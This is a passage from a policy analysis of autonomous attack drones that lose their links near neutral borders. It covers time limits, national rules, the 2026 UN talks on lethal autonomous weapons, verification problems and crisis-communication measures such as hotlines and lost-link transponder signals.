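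A time limit would keep the drone out of the neutral state but leave it very little time to search. At 120 km/h, it needs 30 minutes to reach the border in still air, or just under 26 with a 20 km/h tailwind. A 25-minute limit would therefore stop it short of the border in any wind up to that strength, even if a spoofer misdirected it. But the drone takes 22 minutes to reach the permitted area in still air, which would leave three minutes to find a truck.

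If the drone hits something across the border, the two governments will have genuine but conflicting evidence. The neutral state's radar will show an attack on its territory, while the launching army's mission plan will show that the drone was set to attack only outside that territory. The receiver's log might settle the dispute, but the neutral state holds the wreck that contains it. The launching government could publish its plan to show good faith, but doing so would reveal how it sets its drones' limits and help the enemy spoof the next one.

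### American, Ukrainian and Russian requirements

The United States has the most detailed published rules. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. A jammed drone in that position has to stop because it can't contact the operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from choosing new targets after their communications failed.

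It is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly the Pentagon applies its rules, because it doesn't publish the reviews. The White House review of the directive may loosen the rules. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States sought flexibility in the wording on human judgment in the UN talks, and that both the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules.

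Ukraine's rules are stricter on human control but much less developed in other respects. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. It adds that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons that use AI. Terminal guidance can satisfy the ministry's rule because the pilot chooses the target before the link fails, but the autonomous tests in Crimea do not seem to satisfy it.

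Russia has argued at the UN that each state should decide for itself how to keep human control over its weapons. It has not published a directive as detailed as the Pentagon's, so its practice is more informative than its stated policy. Neither the Molniya drones from Zaporizhzhia nor the later V2Us appear to have had a link to an operator, so whatever control Russian crews had came from the area, route and target types they loaded beforehand.

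### Limits that the enemy ignores

Many Ukrainians argue that a country fighting for its survival cannot accept limits that its enemy ignores. If Ukrainian drones broke off their attacks when they lost their links and Russian drones did not, jamming would protect only the Russian side. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". He expects that this will always conflict with international law to some extent. Ukraine followed similar reasoning in 2025 when it moved to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined.

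Hoskins also doubts that human approval achieves much. He called the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. If he is right, requiring that approval would cause Ukraine to lose many attacks to jamming while catching few mistakes. But his objection is weaker for an FPV pilot who personally finds and marks the target than for an operator who approves a stream of software suggestions.

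The argument from survival is persuasive against a confirmation rule, under which Ukraine could lose 40 per cent of its attacks in the earlier example. It is much less persuasive against a permitted area or a time limit, which hinders Ukraine little when the target is far from any neutral border. Ukraine also has its own reasons to accept those limits. It depends on Poland, Romania and the Baltic states for weapons and supply routes, and the dispute over a stray Ukrainian drone helped bring down Latvia's government in May 2026. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, each side's duties to protect civilians also remain in force even if the other side breaks them.

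The argument also applies only once a country is under attack. Before that, the country could set its drones to require confirmation and change the setting if war began. But a rival could not see the setting, and if it learned of the change through its spies, it might take it as preparation for an attack. The country would also have to make the change early enough to reach every unit, probably at the most dangerous point of the crisis.

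### The UN talks of 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a non-binding report that sets out elements of a possible international instrument. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had substantially diluted the text in the last hours of the talks.

The report covers weapons capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the word "capable" is broad. A drone that normally waits for confirmation would seem to count if it could attack without confirmation. This breadth is useful when outsiders cannot see which setting a weapon is using, but it could also cover many drones that people always control in practice.

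Other parts of the wording are harder to apply to drones. The engagement has to result in loss of life, so a drone that targets only empty fuel tanks or other drones might fall outside the definition until it accidentally kills someone. Earlier drafts covered "functionally integrated" components, while the new text covers weapons and components "operating together". Sari thinks the new wording could cover a distant sensor that only supplies data, and that states might then have to review the sensor's legality as part of a weapon. The group's chair said the two phrases meant the same thing.

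Governments also disagree about what human control requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, limits set before launch could be enough for a drone flying without a link. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step toward a binding treaty.

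Many countries support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but some of the most important military powers do not. On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5 for a resolution urging negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China says it would favour a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, which a French analyst quoted by the newspaper called calculated ambiguity.

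The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for its Seventh Review Conference. Washington had proposed a five-year process toward a non-binding instrument, while campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a result within a year. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on a two-year process, in which the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a treaty was still open.

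The convention works by consensus, so one state can block or delay a decision. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Excélsior had reported before the conference that Russia was trying to stop the European Union from using it to denounce the war in Ukraine. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. A group of willing states could then write stricter rules, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but Russia and the United States could stay out.

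The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control. The second ban could matter a great deal for drones near borders. An army might know exactly how its drone behaves when its navigation system gives the correct position, but have little idea where it would go if the position were false. Whether such a drone is predictable would depend on the jamming the army should have expected, and negotiators have not settled how to judge that.

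### Checking what software will do

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare verifying an AI treaty with verifying the 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile. The SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, because nobody can yet examine a model and prove to every expert's satisfaction how it will behave.

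Inspectors could still check hardware by confirming that a drone has an antenna for receiving commands, measuring its fuel tank and testing a mechanical timer on its warhead. But a permitted area or a confirmation rule exists only in software, which a crew can replace in minutes after the inspectors leave. With cheap drones, inspectors would also have to inspect hundreds of small workshops instead of a few missile factories.

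Confidence-building measures avoid part of this problem because, as Fujimoto and Benz explain, they reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits on weapons. Each side can judge such a measure by whether its rival answers the phone or gives accurate warnings, without reading the rival's code.

### Measures for a crisis

In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on autonomous incidents. In his 2026 article on strategic stability, Horowitz describes it as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It could build on American talks with China about incidents at sea. After an incident involving a drone with a false position, the agreement could oblige governments to exchange receiver logs and radar tracks within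 a set number of hours. Governments could also tell each other in advance what their drones do after losing their radio link. No rivals are known to have tried such an agreement for autonomous weapons, and one between Russia and Ukraine is unlikely while they are at war. Russia and NATO would have more use for one because they are not at war.

| Measure | Closest precedent | What the other side could check |
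|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement | US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972 | Whether meetings happen and logs match radar tracks |
| Hotline | US–Russian military line, 2022 | Whether someone answers, though the answer may be false |
| Border warning | Belarus to Poland, 2025; Ukraine to Romania, 2026 | Whether a drone appears where the caller expected it |
| Lost-link signal | Civil transponder code for uncrewed aircraft | Whether a drone is transmitting it |
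| Political declaration | Sixty countries have endorsed one | Very little |

Governments have tried hotlines most often. The Pentagon and the Russian defence ministry set one up in March 2022 to prevent clashes near Ukraine, and by that November, according to American officials, the two sides had used it once. A hotline helps only if the officer who answers knows something useful, and after a drone has lost its link, its own army may know only the time and place of the last contact.

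Even an automatic message that the link has failed could give a neighbour valuable warning. If a crew last tracked a Geran 90 km from the border, the drone needs half an hour to get there at 180 km/h, enough time to launch fighters or close an airport. In September 2025 Belarus warned Poland of approaching drones, as Poland's chief of staff confirmed. Ukraine warned Romania about the boat in Constanța only the morning after the crew lost contact. An automatic message would have given Romania the whole night to look for it.

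An army in combat has reasons not to warn a neighbouring state about a stray drone. Romania might pass a Russian warning to Ukraine, which would then learn about an attack in progress. Russia could reduce that risk by waiting until the drone had flown past its target, but the neighbour would then have less time to respond. A government could also send a drone across a border deliberately and report it as lost to make the flight look accidental. Even then, the warning would give the receiving state a chance to shoot the drone down, and that state could check each warning against its own radar to decide how far to trust the next one.

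Markings would help a neighbouring country tell a lost drone from one still under control. The marking would have to be a radio signal, because paint can't be seen at night or from 10 km away. Civil aviation already has such a signal, transponder code 7400, which an uncrewed aircraft transmits when it loses its control link. An attack drone would not broadcast over enemy territory, because the signal would give away its position, but designers could program it to start transmitting when it left its permitted area. If the drone's position data were false, however, it might cross the border without transmitting because it computed that it was still inside the area. A timer would be more reliable, since a drone still flying ten minutes after its planned impact is almost certainly lost, whatever position its receiver gives.

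The broadest measure already in place is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an American initiative that sixty countries have endorsed, according to Horowitz. It sets shared norms but doesn't provide for inspections, and as of late 2024 neither Russia nor China had endorsed it. Horowitz also cites the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep human control over nuclear weapons as evidence that rivals can find a common interest in avoiding accidental war. But leaders already wanted to keep nuclear decisions for themselves, while commanders under heavy jamming have much more to lose by keeping every drone strike under human control.
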